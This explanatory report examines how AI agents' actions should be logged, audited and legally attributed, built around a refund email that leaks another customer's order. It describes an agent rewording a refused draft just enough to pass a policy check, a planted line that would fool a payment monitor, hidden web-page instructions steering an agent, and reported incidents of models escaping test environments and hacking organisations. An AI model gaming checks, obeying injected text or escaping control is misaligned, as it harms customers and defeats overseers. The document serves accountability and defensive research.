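For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. All of these approvals were in the users' messages, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools was an approval tool, so a conversation record would include the approvals but a log of tool calls alone would not. The researchers didn't measure detection on these runs because τ-bench has no labelled attacks.

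### What extra fields can do

Kekatos and colleagues also tested the effect of more detailed records. They applied the rule about moving money to AgentDojo's banking runs, adding fields to the record one level at a time.

| What the record contains | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Flagged runs that one planted line would clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
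| Also the payee's identity | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also proof that the payee came from a real look-up | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also approvals | No data | No data | No data |
| Also times and system state | No data | No data | No data |

When the record included the payee's identity, MonPoly could let a transfer pass if the same payee had appeared in earlier account data. This nearly halved the false alarms but also made MonPoly miss some real attacks. The comparison included only 25 benign runs, but the result held across runs by all the models in AgentDojo's collection. Among 700 benign banking runs, the extra field removed 75 false alarms and added none.

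An attacker could defeat this check by planting one line that listed the attacker's account as a known payee. The researchers fixed this by trusting a name only if it was returned by a look-up the agent had made. The fix requires a link between each request and its result, which Sharif's format for calls already includes. The two versions of the check gave identical results on ordinary runs, so an operator who never tested the original with an attack wouldn't discover the weakness.

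### Telling a poor record from a poor judge

An auditor may fail to find the fault in a run because the record lacks the necessary detail or because the auditor misses what the record shows, so a more detailed record might not help. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving the same auditor different records of a run, or different auditors the same record.

Better judges raised scores on the same Who&When logs. The best early score was 14.2%, binary search with newer models reached between 31.5% and 37.5%, and DeFA reached 52.7%. The papers may have combined the runs in different ways, so the early and late figures are only roughly comparable. Still, much of the early failure must have been due to the judges, since better ones found the answer without any change to the record.

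On R-Judge, a set of labelled agent runs, MonPoly's five rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe runs and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe runs involved privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice, which fixed rules about approvals can't recognise. GPT-5.4 judged 91.8% of the runs correctly in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so the records did contain evidence of harm, but recognising it took a judge that could understand the text.

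The banking test did the reverse, changing the record and keeping the same program to check the rule. Some of the 29.3% false-alarm rate still came from that program, MonPoly, which has to be told which tools count as risky. The researchers sorted them by keywords in the tools' names. Under four ways of sorting, the share of benign runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

Longer logs can also make it harder for a model to find the fault. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that removes irrelevant parts of a log before a model analyzes it. The filter raised one method's accuracy in finding the faulty step by 8.1 percentage points, to 50.0%. An operator can still record everything, run the filter on a copy, and keep the full log for anyone who wants to check the result.

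A company can test its records by giving a sample to experienced people and asking them to find the fault without a tight time limit. If they find faults that its model misses, the company needs a better judge. If they also fail, they should list what they would have needed to know, and the company can decide whether to record it.

In the refund example, no judge could find the leak in a log of digests, so missing it shows that a model is a poor judge only if the log contains the full content.

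## Who has to answer under each kind of record

Suppose the auditor traces the leak in the refund example to the second draft, which kept the dental order. A model wrote that draft, and nobody can discipline a model or take it to court. The dental practice wants a person or company to explain what happened, and whom it blames will depend partly on the company's records.

### What it means to answer for something

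Ojewale and colleagues' broader sense of accountability is close to a widely used definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens describes a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, his term for whoever has the standing to judge it.

Several forums could examine the refund email. The dental practice can complain to the company, which can question the employee who approved the email and take its own complaint to whoever supplied the agent. These forums may reach different answers without contradicting one another, because the company may owe the practice an apology even if no employee did anything wrong.

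Nian and colleagues' verdict includes a field for the responsible component or chain of components. In the refund example, that could be the policy check, but a policy check can't give an explanation, so somebody still has to find out who chose it and why.

Helen Nissenbaum explained why it is hard to hold people accountable for harm involving computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One obstacle is the problem of many hands, which means that when many people contribute to a system, no one person may seem to have contributed enough to be blamed. Her main case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. The other obstacles she described are that people treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

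The leak in the refund example has at least five sets of hands.

| Party | Contribution to the leak | What the party knew |
|---|---|---|
| User | Asked for the email | The limit on other accounts, but not what the drafts contained |
| Approver | Approved the second draft | That draft and nothing else |
| Operator | Gave the agent access to whole payment batches, and chose the policy check and the approval screen | How the system worked, but nothing about this email |
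| Model developer | Trained the model that kept the order in the draft | Nothing about this task |
| Mail service | Delivered the email | The text and the recipient, with no reason to object |

### Who looks responsible in each record

An auditor who opens the call log will probably start with call 7, the last call that had an effect, in which the refund agent used the email tool. Starting there is useful for investigating the duplicate, because call 6 is right before it and the remedy is to change how the harness handles time-outs. It is less useful for the leak, because the email tool sent exactly the text it received. If the log has full content, the auditor can work back to call 2 and ask why an agent writing to one customer could read about another's order, which the operator has to answer. If the log has only digests, she may never trace the leak back further than the email tool.

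In an action record, the approver is often the most prominent person. The record of the refund email contains a name, a time and the word "approved", and a manager looking for someone to blame may stop there. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this pattern to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. In two of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the equipment had given them confusing information.

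The approver in the refund example fits this description fairly well. They had real power to stop the email, and a careful reader might have asked whose order it was. The company could test this by showing the same screen to several other experienced approvers. If most of them approve the email, the screen is the main problem and replacing the approver won't help. If most of them refuse, the company has good reason to ask the approver for an explanation. The company can run this test only if it saved what the approver saw.

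A conversation record draws attention to the user's instruction. Here that helps the user, who explicitly ruled out information from other accounts. If the user had written "explain the delay fully", the transcript would make the leak look like the user's idea, even though the user could not have known what the agent would find in the payment batch.

The transcript also contains the refusal, which the approver never saw. That shifts attention to the operator, who designed an approval screen that didn't show it. Somebody made that design decision months earlier, perhaps against a colleague's advice, and the evidence is in design documents and risk reviews, not in the transcript. This is a good reason to keep the separate entries for approvals and waivers that Ojewale and colleagues propose.

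A reader may also conclude that the model disobeyed the user's limit, which is close to what Nissenbaum called blaming the computer. That conclusion would be wrong if compaction had removed the limit from the model's input.

| Record | Who tends to look responsible | When this is misleading | What the auditor also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Whoever carried out the last call | The content was already wrong | Full results of earlier calls |
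| Actions | The approver | The approver lacked an important fact | The screen the approver saw |
| Conversation | The user or the model | The operator's design caused the failure | Design decisions and compaction records |
| State transfers | Whoever runs the harness | The model had the limit in its input and ignored it | The model's exact input and output |
| Exchanges | Whoever signed the disputed message | The signer was acting for someone else | The chain of permissions |

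None of these records contains much evidence about the model developer. A version number identifies the model, but a single run can't show whether that model often rewords a refused draft just enough to pass. Finding out takes many runs, preferably from many customers, and an operator has records only of its own runs.

### A proof that the shares may not add up

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that, for some systems, an auditor who finds several parties at fault has no acceptable way to divide responsibility among them. Shah and Kathrotia cite this result as a limit on their own proposal and distinguish tracing a technical failure from allocating legal or organisational responsibility.

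Tibebu and Shemtaga set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome among people and AI agents:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the chance of the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
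- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They then measure an AI agent's autonomy in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest product of the two among the AI agents in a feedback loop with people.

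The proof concerns an outcome that only the members of such a loop can affect. If the smallest loop has k members, it runs as follows:

1. By attributability, only those k members can have a share.
2. According to a lemma in the paper, none of them can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By foreseeability, each share is therefore at most 1 − Λ, and the total is at most k(1 − Λ).
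4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if k(1 − Λ) < 1, or equivalently if Λ > 1 − 1/k.

Non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction, so three of the requirements are enough to produce it.

If an approver comments on an agent's drafts and the agent revises them, the two form a loop with a threshold of 0.5. If the agent's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.9, Λ is 0.72. Each member's share is then at most 0.28, so at least 44% of the responsibility can't be assigned to either. In the paper's examples, a hospital system scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667, while a trading system scores 0.621 and would cross the threshold with slightly more autonomy.

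The result depends on three main assumptions. First, each AI agent's behaviour must be a weighted mix of what its supervisor would want and a policy of its own, though the paper shows that an approximate mix is enough. Second, a party must be at least partly able to foresee an outcome if and only if its actions affect it. Third, the feedback must settle into a single stable result.

### Why the proof is weaker than it looks

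The foreseeability requirement is much too strict. Courts and employers regularly hold people fully responsible for harm that was unlikely when they acted. Under the requirement, however, a driver who knowingly takes a 1% risk of a crash, and then crashes, can have at most 1% of the responsibility. If nobody else contributed, the other 99% is unassigned. This case involves no AI and no feedback, so it also undermines the claim that systems without feedback loops can always meet all four requirements.

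The lemma is doubtful too. If an outcome occurs 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing about a group of agents can still predict it with about 95% confidence. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the final bound leaves it out.

The most important problem for audit records is that the proof assigns no share of responsibility to anyone outside the loop and treats the design of the agents inside it as fixed. The company that chose the policy check and the developer that trained the model would therefore bear no responsibility, even though their decisions made the leak possible.

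Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their result on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated the unassigned share as 1 − k(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ passes the threshold, so the test could hardly have failed. They acknowledge that the test only checks the model's internal consistency and that nobody has yet measured these quantities in deployed systems.

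The paper also concludes that audits can't remove the impossibility unless autonomy falls. This is partly a matter of definition, because the paper would count some improvements in oversight as reductions in the agent's epistemic autonomy. If the approval screen had shown the source of the dental order, for example, the approver could have foreseen the leak, but the paper would count this as such a reduction. A log that people read only afterwards can't change what anyone could have foreseen.

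The proof shows that a particular way of dividing responsibility can fail, not that nobody can be held to account. In Bovens's sense of accountability, the approver and the company can each owe a full explanation, and their shares need not add up to 1. Courts can also hold several defendants fully liable for the same harm, which Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite as a precedent for shared accountability.

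### When a product causes damage

Lawmakers generally start from the position that a person or company must answer for what software does. An Australian parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. By Neely's summary of Recommendation 22, when an agent carries out a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. For the refund email, this would be the company, just as if an employee had written it. The recommendation has no legal force by itself.

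A 2026 brief from the technology policy council of the ACM, a professional body for computing, considered the White House's national AI framework and joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies. The council found that neither fully resolves who is accountable for autonomous agents, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

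*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets rules for defective products, including software, that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026.

The directive wouldn't help the dental practice. It covers only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. A leaked business order is none of these, so the practice would have to rely on other law, such as contract law.

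Suppose instead that a consumer buys an agent to tidy up a home computer, and it deletes years of family photographs. A claim could then proceed like this:

1. The consumer presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.
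3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage, provided the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. A court would find a record of the deletion as one action, with links to the underlying calls, much easier to follow than thousands of unsorted calls. A court can order the consumer to disclose evidence that the manufacturer needs for its defence, and an instruction in the conversation to "delete everything old" could be the manufacturer's best evidence.

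The disclosure rule covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a manufacturer that never logged the deletion may not trigger the presumption in step 3. But if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must still presume the defect, the causal link or both, whichever the consumer shows to be likely. A manufacturer with a poor log would then have little evidence to rebut the presumption.

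The directive also makes it less important for the consumer to identify which component failed. The agent's manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it integrated, such as a model, and the component's manufacturer can be liable too. Companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, which means the consumer can claim the full amount from any one of them. The companies then divide the cost among themselves under national law, and may well need records that distinguish the model from the harness to do so.

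A third party's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If an outside contractor had approved the deletion, the manufacturer of a defective agent would still owe full compensation. This is close to the opposite of Elish's crumple zone. But a court may reduce the compensation if the consumer was also at fault.

These rules mostly concern manufacturers, which include companies that develop an agent for their own use but not normally those that buy a finished agent and use it unchanged.

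### When an agent makes a contract

The United Nations' commission on international trade law published a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* with a guide for governments (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a template, so it has legal force only where a country enacts it.

Article 7 attributes each action of an automated system to a person or company. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this is whoever has the strongest link to the action, and identifying them may depend on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person needn't have known about the system's individual operations, and a surprising result alone doesn't prevent attribution.

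In the fee dispute between the company and its payment provider, the message "Agreed" would therefore be attributed to the company, even if nobody there read it. Whether the company had agreed to $15 or $25 would depend on the offer it was replying to, not on Article 7. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability, so attributing the message to the company wouldn't settle what the company owes.

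Countries can add an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. Suppose the provider's agent had raised the fee to $2,500 for a small refund, and the company's agent had accepted. The provider couldn't rely on the acceptance if two conditions were met:

- The company could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept.
- The provider knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

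The company could use records of earlier deals to show what was normal. Evidence of what the provider knew may exist only in the provider's records, and the Model Law gives the company no right to see them. It leaves disclosure to other laws, although the guide mentions operation logs as an example of what those laws might cover.

UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions concerns the output the parties rely on, not the separate operations that produced it. This is a reason to record each action or exchange, with the call log as supporting evidence. Under Article 10, a party also can't escape the consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system.

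Companies could use contracts, without waiting for legislation, to agree on how to attribute their agents' messages and which records each side must keep. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is part of a joint project with UNCITRAL to write terms that companies can put into their own contracts.

### Who keeps the records coherent

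Somebody also has to be responsible for the records themselves. In a report that accompanies the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide this work among several parties:

- Agent developers build the logging, which should cover inputs, tool calls, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
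- Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs and monitor them.
- Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the audit trails coherent across agents and organisations.

This division is sensible when one company coordinates the agents, because its software handles the handovers that separate logs might miss. But the company and its payment provider share no orchestration layer, so in the fee dispute nobody would have the duty unless their contract assigned it.

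The operator of the orchestration layer may also be one of the parties under investigation. Keeping a coherent log gives that operator some influence over how a failure looks, though it doesn't make the operator responsible for every failure recorded in it.

The report's guidance on auditability gives model developers no separate duty. Under its principle on identity, they should signal material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning. That would help an operator notice that its agent started rewording refused drafts after an update, but wouldn't supply the evidence from other customers' runs.

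Bengio and colleagues also cite an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of an agent's actions, so they can check its work without approving every step. The ledger would be useful, but a company could later argue that the user had it and should have noticed the agent's mistake. The user would then be in the same position as the approver in the refund example. A ledger is fair evidence against a user only if it contained the important facts and the user had enough time to act on them.

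## What must be kept, for how long, and who may read it

A call log with full content contains the dental practice's $2,400 order in five places. The auditor needs that text to find the leak, but everyone else who can open the log can read the order too, so keeping the log could easily lead to a second disclosure.

A log of tool names would be of little use to a thief or an auditor. Full conversations are the most revealing records, because people tell a chatbot about their health, money and work while asking for something else. A lawsuit about ChatGPT has tested how many conversations a court will make a company hand over.

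### The fight over 20 million conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York, alleging that it trained ChatGPT on their work without permission. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), the publishers wanted ChatGPT user logs to see how people use it to create outputs that the publishers say infringe their copyrights.

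In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted the 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more. OpenAI planned to search the sample and hand over the conversations related to the publishers' articles. In October the publishers demanded the entire sample and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, which OpenAI denies making.

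Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November to produce the whole sample, and in December she declined to reconsider. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld her orders, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

### What OpenAI objected to

In its December brief, OpenAI (2025) argued mainly on behalf of its users, who had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. OpenAI was removing names, contact details and numeric identifiers from the sample, but it said this process was not designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone directly, such as medical information, source code or a trading strategy. The refund agent's second draft had the same flaw, since it removed the practice's name but kept the order.

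Removing names may not hide people's identities either. OpenAI cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 users, with their names removed. Two reporters at the Times identified one of the users from her searches.

The audit unit also mattered in the parties' disagreement about a precedent. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California court had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, and that it contained queries and responses, whereas the ChatGPT sample contained entire conversations, each with multiple prompt-output pairs. If the average conversation had four pairs, 20 million conversations would contain 80 million pairs, sixteen times the size of Anthropic's sample.

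A conversation also links its pairs. Someone might name their employer in the first message and describe an illness in the ninth. A reader could connect the two from the whole conversation, but probably not from shuffled pairs. The same link would let an auditor connect a user's early instruction to an email sent much later, so splitting up the conversation protects the user but weakens the evidence.

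OpenAI proposed a narrower search. It would look for the publishers' text in the sample, using search terms and matching runs of words, and produce the conversations it found. The parties would use classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type without anyone reading them, on the rest. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample, and Wang's order covered at least 16,000 times that number.

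### Why the judges ordered the whole sample

Wang found all 20 million conversations relevant, according to the passages OpenAI quoted. Any that reproduced the publishers' articles bore on the publishers' claims. The others were relevant because OpenAI argues, as part of its defence, that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work.

She called the users' privacy concerns "sincere" but relied on three safeguards: the parties had cut the sample from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order limited what the recipients could do with the logs. The smaller sample protects most users, but not those still in it. The protective order limits how far the text can spread once the publishers' lawyers and experts have it.

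Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. A district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. His ruling therefore means her balance was permissible, and another judge could reasonably strike a different one.

The publishers objected that a search might reveal their lawyers' preparation. OpenAI answered that both sides had used the same methods for months without either raising this concern. A stronger objection is that a search for matching words misses paraphrases. For example, a search for "$2,400" would miss "a large equipment order". OpenAI would also have been searching for evidence against itself.

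A compromise of handing over the matches plus a small random sample of everything else would do little to show what the search missed, because relevant conversations are so rare that the sample would contain hardly any. At the publishers' highest estimate, 20,000 random conversations would include about one relevant one, and finding a hundred would take roughly 1.7 million. A neutral expert could have read a sample of that size without exposing it to the publishers, which seems a better balance than either side's proposal.

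These were consumer chats, not audit records, but an operator that keeps complete conversations faces the same risk. It may save them to investigate its agents and later have to give them to an opponent in an unrelated dispute. Courts applying the EU's product liability rules can also order disclosure.

### Stored but not searchable

In an earlier brief, OpenAI (2025) said it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only limited metadata, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every conversation that mentioned The New York Times, OpenAI would have to decompress and process billions of them. It began preparing the 20 million conversations in August 2025, and on 10 December it still expected to need a few more days.

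Four months may be tolerable in a lawsuit, but it is too long when an agent is still sending customers' data to the wrong people. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wants federal agencies to plan their logging so that they can use the logs during an attack.

An operator can compress its transcripts and still find the right one if it keeps a small index outside the archive. For each email, the index needs the time, the session identifier and a protected form of the recipient's address. When a customer complains, the auditor can then open one conversation without opening the others.

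### What the rules ask for

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record "events", which could mean calls, actions or conversations. The requirement is more specific for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where the log must cover each period of use, which is close to a session. Where Articles 19 and 26(6) apply, companies must keep the logs for at least six months.

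*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a set of voluntary guidelines from 2026, comes closer to naming a unit for logging. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends detailed logs of agents' decisions and actions, according to *CISA releases guidance on the careful adoption of agentic AI services* (McMurrough, 2026). The minimum list of what to record from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, looks more like a call log.

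| Rule or guidance | What to record | Closest unit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events | None in particular |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Each period of use | Session |
| Guidance from the six agencies | Agents' decisions and actions | Action |
| Cloud Security Alliance | At least prompts, outputs, tool calls and retrieval queries | Call |

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It followed disclosures over the summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test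 highly capable agents with little supervision, but it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" as practice 5 and shutting down the undesired activity as practice 6. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's official replacement for "AI" since an executive order in September 2026.) Nobody should leave a dangerous agent running just to improve the log, so this order makes most sense if the harness has been copying evidence elsewhere all along and stopping the agent destroys none of it.

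The same document recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computers that the organisation discards after a run. If the harness saves its log only on such a computer, the log is lost when the computer is discarded. The document also recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which could supply a second record from outside the harness.

The document's definitions affect what is worth keeping. A "control incident" involves significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If hidden instructions on a web page caused the agent's behaviour, the agencies don't treat that behaviour as the primary cause of a control incident. To find out whether this happened, an investigator needs the text the model received, which a list of tool calls may not include. The document also covers near-misses, in which nothing went wrong but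 there was a foreseeable risk that something would. A company that saves full records only after an incident will have little to learn from when it recognises a near-miss weeks later.

In October 2026 NIST renamed its project for adapting its controls to AI agents. At the start of December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed no finished set of controls for agents.

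### How much space the records take

In Shah and Kathrotia's simple storage estimate, a run with 1,000 recorded transfers produces 512,000 bytes, at 512 bytes per record. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, or roughly 94 terabytes over six months.

The estimate excludes the text itself, which could take far more space depending on how the operator saves it. Suppose each of the 1,000 steps adds 2,000 bytes of text and involves one model call. Saving every piece of text once takes 2 megabytes. But each model call contains the whole history so far, so a log with the full input of every call takes:

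2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 2,000 × 500,500 ≈ 1 billion bytes

That is a gigabyte, about 500 times as much, although compaction would reduce it.

| What the operator saves | One run of 1,000 steps | A million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Records of 512 bytes | 0.5 MB | 0.5 TB |
| All text, saved once | 2 MB | 2 TB |
| Full input of every model call | 1 GB | 1,000 TB |
| Full screenshots | Hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes | Hundreds to thousands of terabytes |

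The operator can avoid most of the repetition by saving each piece of text once and listing, for every call, the digests of the pieces that went into it. With 32-byte digests, the lists take about 16 megabytes. The records would take about a fiftieth of the space, and an auditor could still rebuild the exact input of any call.

Screenshots are harder to shrink than command output, because the harness can often run a command again but can't capture a web page that has since changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only part of the screen, saving only what changed between images, or removing personal data before saving the images. If the operator saves only the area around the button an agent clicked, the auditor may miss a message elsewhere on the screen that led the agent to click it.

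Storage hardly matters for the company with the refund agent, because fifteen call records at 512 bytes each take less than 8 kilobytes and the text is short. The main drawback of keeping the text is the risk of holding other people's information.

### Hiding the text from most readers

Digests are the simplest protection. As the refund example showed, an auditor can use them to confirm that two texts match, but not to learn what either one contains. They also protect short values badly. If a log contains the digest of an eight-digit account number, a thief can quickly compute the digests of all 100 million possible numbers and find the match.

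A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so the thief would need the key as well. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in the log and keeping the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or open to only a few people. Keyed hashes can make it harder for an auditor to compare two organisations' logs, though. If the company and the mail service use different keys, the same address produces different values, and she can't match the entries without help from both.

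An auditor who has the key can read the full text of encrypted records. But if the operator holds the only key, the operator decides who can investigate, and losing the key makes the evidence unreadable. Using a separate key for each conversation also makes deletion easier, because the company can make one conversation unreadable by destroying its key. The hash chain will still verify because it contains only digests.

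Redaction removes particular details before most people see the record, but the redaction program has to recognise what is private. One that looks for names and account numbers would leave the dental order in the log, just as the company's policy check left it in the email. A stricter program might remove the order, and the auditor would then have no sign of the leak.

Consistent labels are a better choice here. If the program replaces the two customers' names with "Customer A" and "Customer B" everywhere, and the disputed order with "an order of Customer B", the auditor can see that an email to A contained information about B without learning who either of them is. But the program has to know whose order it was. That information is in the result of call 2 but not in the email, so the program needs the lineage of the text.

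| Protection | What the auditor may be unable to check |
|---|---|
| Digest, with the text deleted | What the text meant or disclosed |
| Keyed hash | Whether an entry matches another organisation's log |
| Encryption | Anything, if the key is lost or its holder refuses |
| Redaction | Whether a removed detail was the one that leaked |
| Early deletion of the text | Any complaint that arrives afterwards |

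### How long to keep it

A company can't count on its model provider to keep a copy. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post about investigating agents, gives OpenAI's published default retention period for its API as 30 days, or zero for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Such an agreement is good for privacy, but it leaves the customer's own log as the only full record of what the model received.

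Suppose the company keeps its own logs for six months. If the dental practice complains after 45 days, the provider's copy may be gone, but the company can still check its own. If the practice learns of the leak after eight months, perhaps from the customer, both copies will be gone. Keeping everything for years would solve this, but a thief or an opposing lawyer could then obtain years of private text.

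Many companies could reasonably keep the full text for a short period and the small records with digests, approvals and outcomes for a longer one. After the first period, the auditor could still establish that a person approved an email and that the agent sent it twice, but she could no longer read the email. The company could keep the text longer for runs with a refusal, a time-out or an unanswered question. The refund run would qualify because it had both a refusal and a time-out. This rule would miss leaks that triggered no warning, which people tend to discover late.

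Once a complaint arrives, the company also has to stop automatically deleting any records it concerns, including records of the sessions that supplied the agent's memories.

Fixed retention periods are difficult to apply to agents with memory. An agent might save a note in January and act on it in November. With six-month retention, the auditor would find the note but not the conversation or web page it came from, so she couldn't tell whether the user had said it or an attacker had planted it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want operators to keep the parts of a session that fed a memory for as long as that memory exists. If the agent never deletes its memories, the operator would have to keep those parts indefinitely. Giving each note an expiry date limits how much text the operator must store and the chance that the agent acts on outdated information.

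### Who reads it

A machine will be the first to read most records. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson, who reports this, adds that the new federal guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone.

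Automated reading can help protect privacy. OpenAI describes a study of one million ChatGPT messages in which no researcher was allowed to see the contents. An operator could check its transcripts the same way and let a person open only those a model flags. That person would never see the harmful runs the model missed, so someone still has to read a few unflagged transcripts. As the publishers' case showed, a few may not be enough to find a rare failure.

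Outside auditors can review the records more independently. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with them, but each auditor is another person with access to customers' information, and sometimes to trade secrets like the hotel prices in the airline example. An auditor can often start with the action records and then request the text of particular sessions. If the company logs each request and its reason, it can later show who read what.

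The dental practice has perhaps the strongest claim to an explanation, but it shouldn't get the whole conversation, which also covers the other customer's refund. The company can give it the sentence that disclosed its order, the time of each delivery and an account of how the order got into the email. Somebody at the company has to be able to read the rest of the conversation to write that account honestly.
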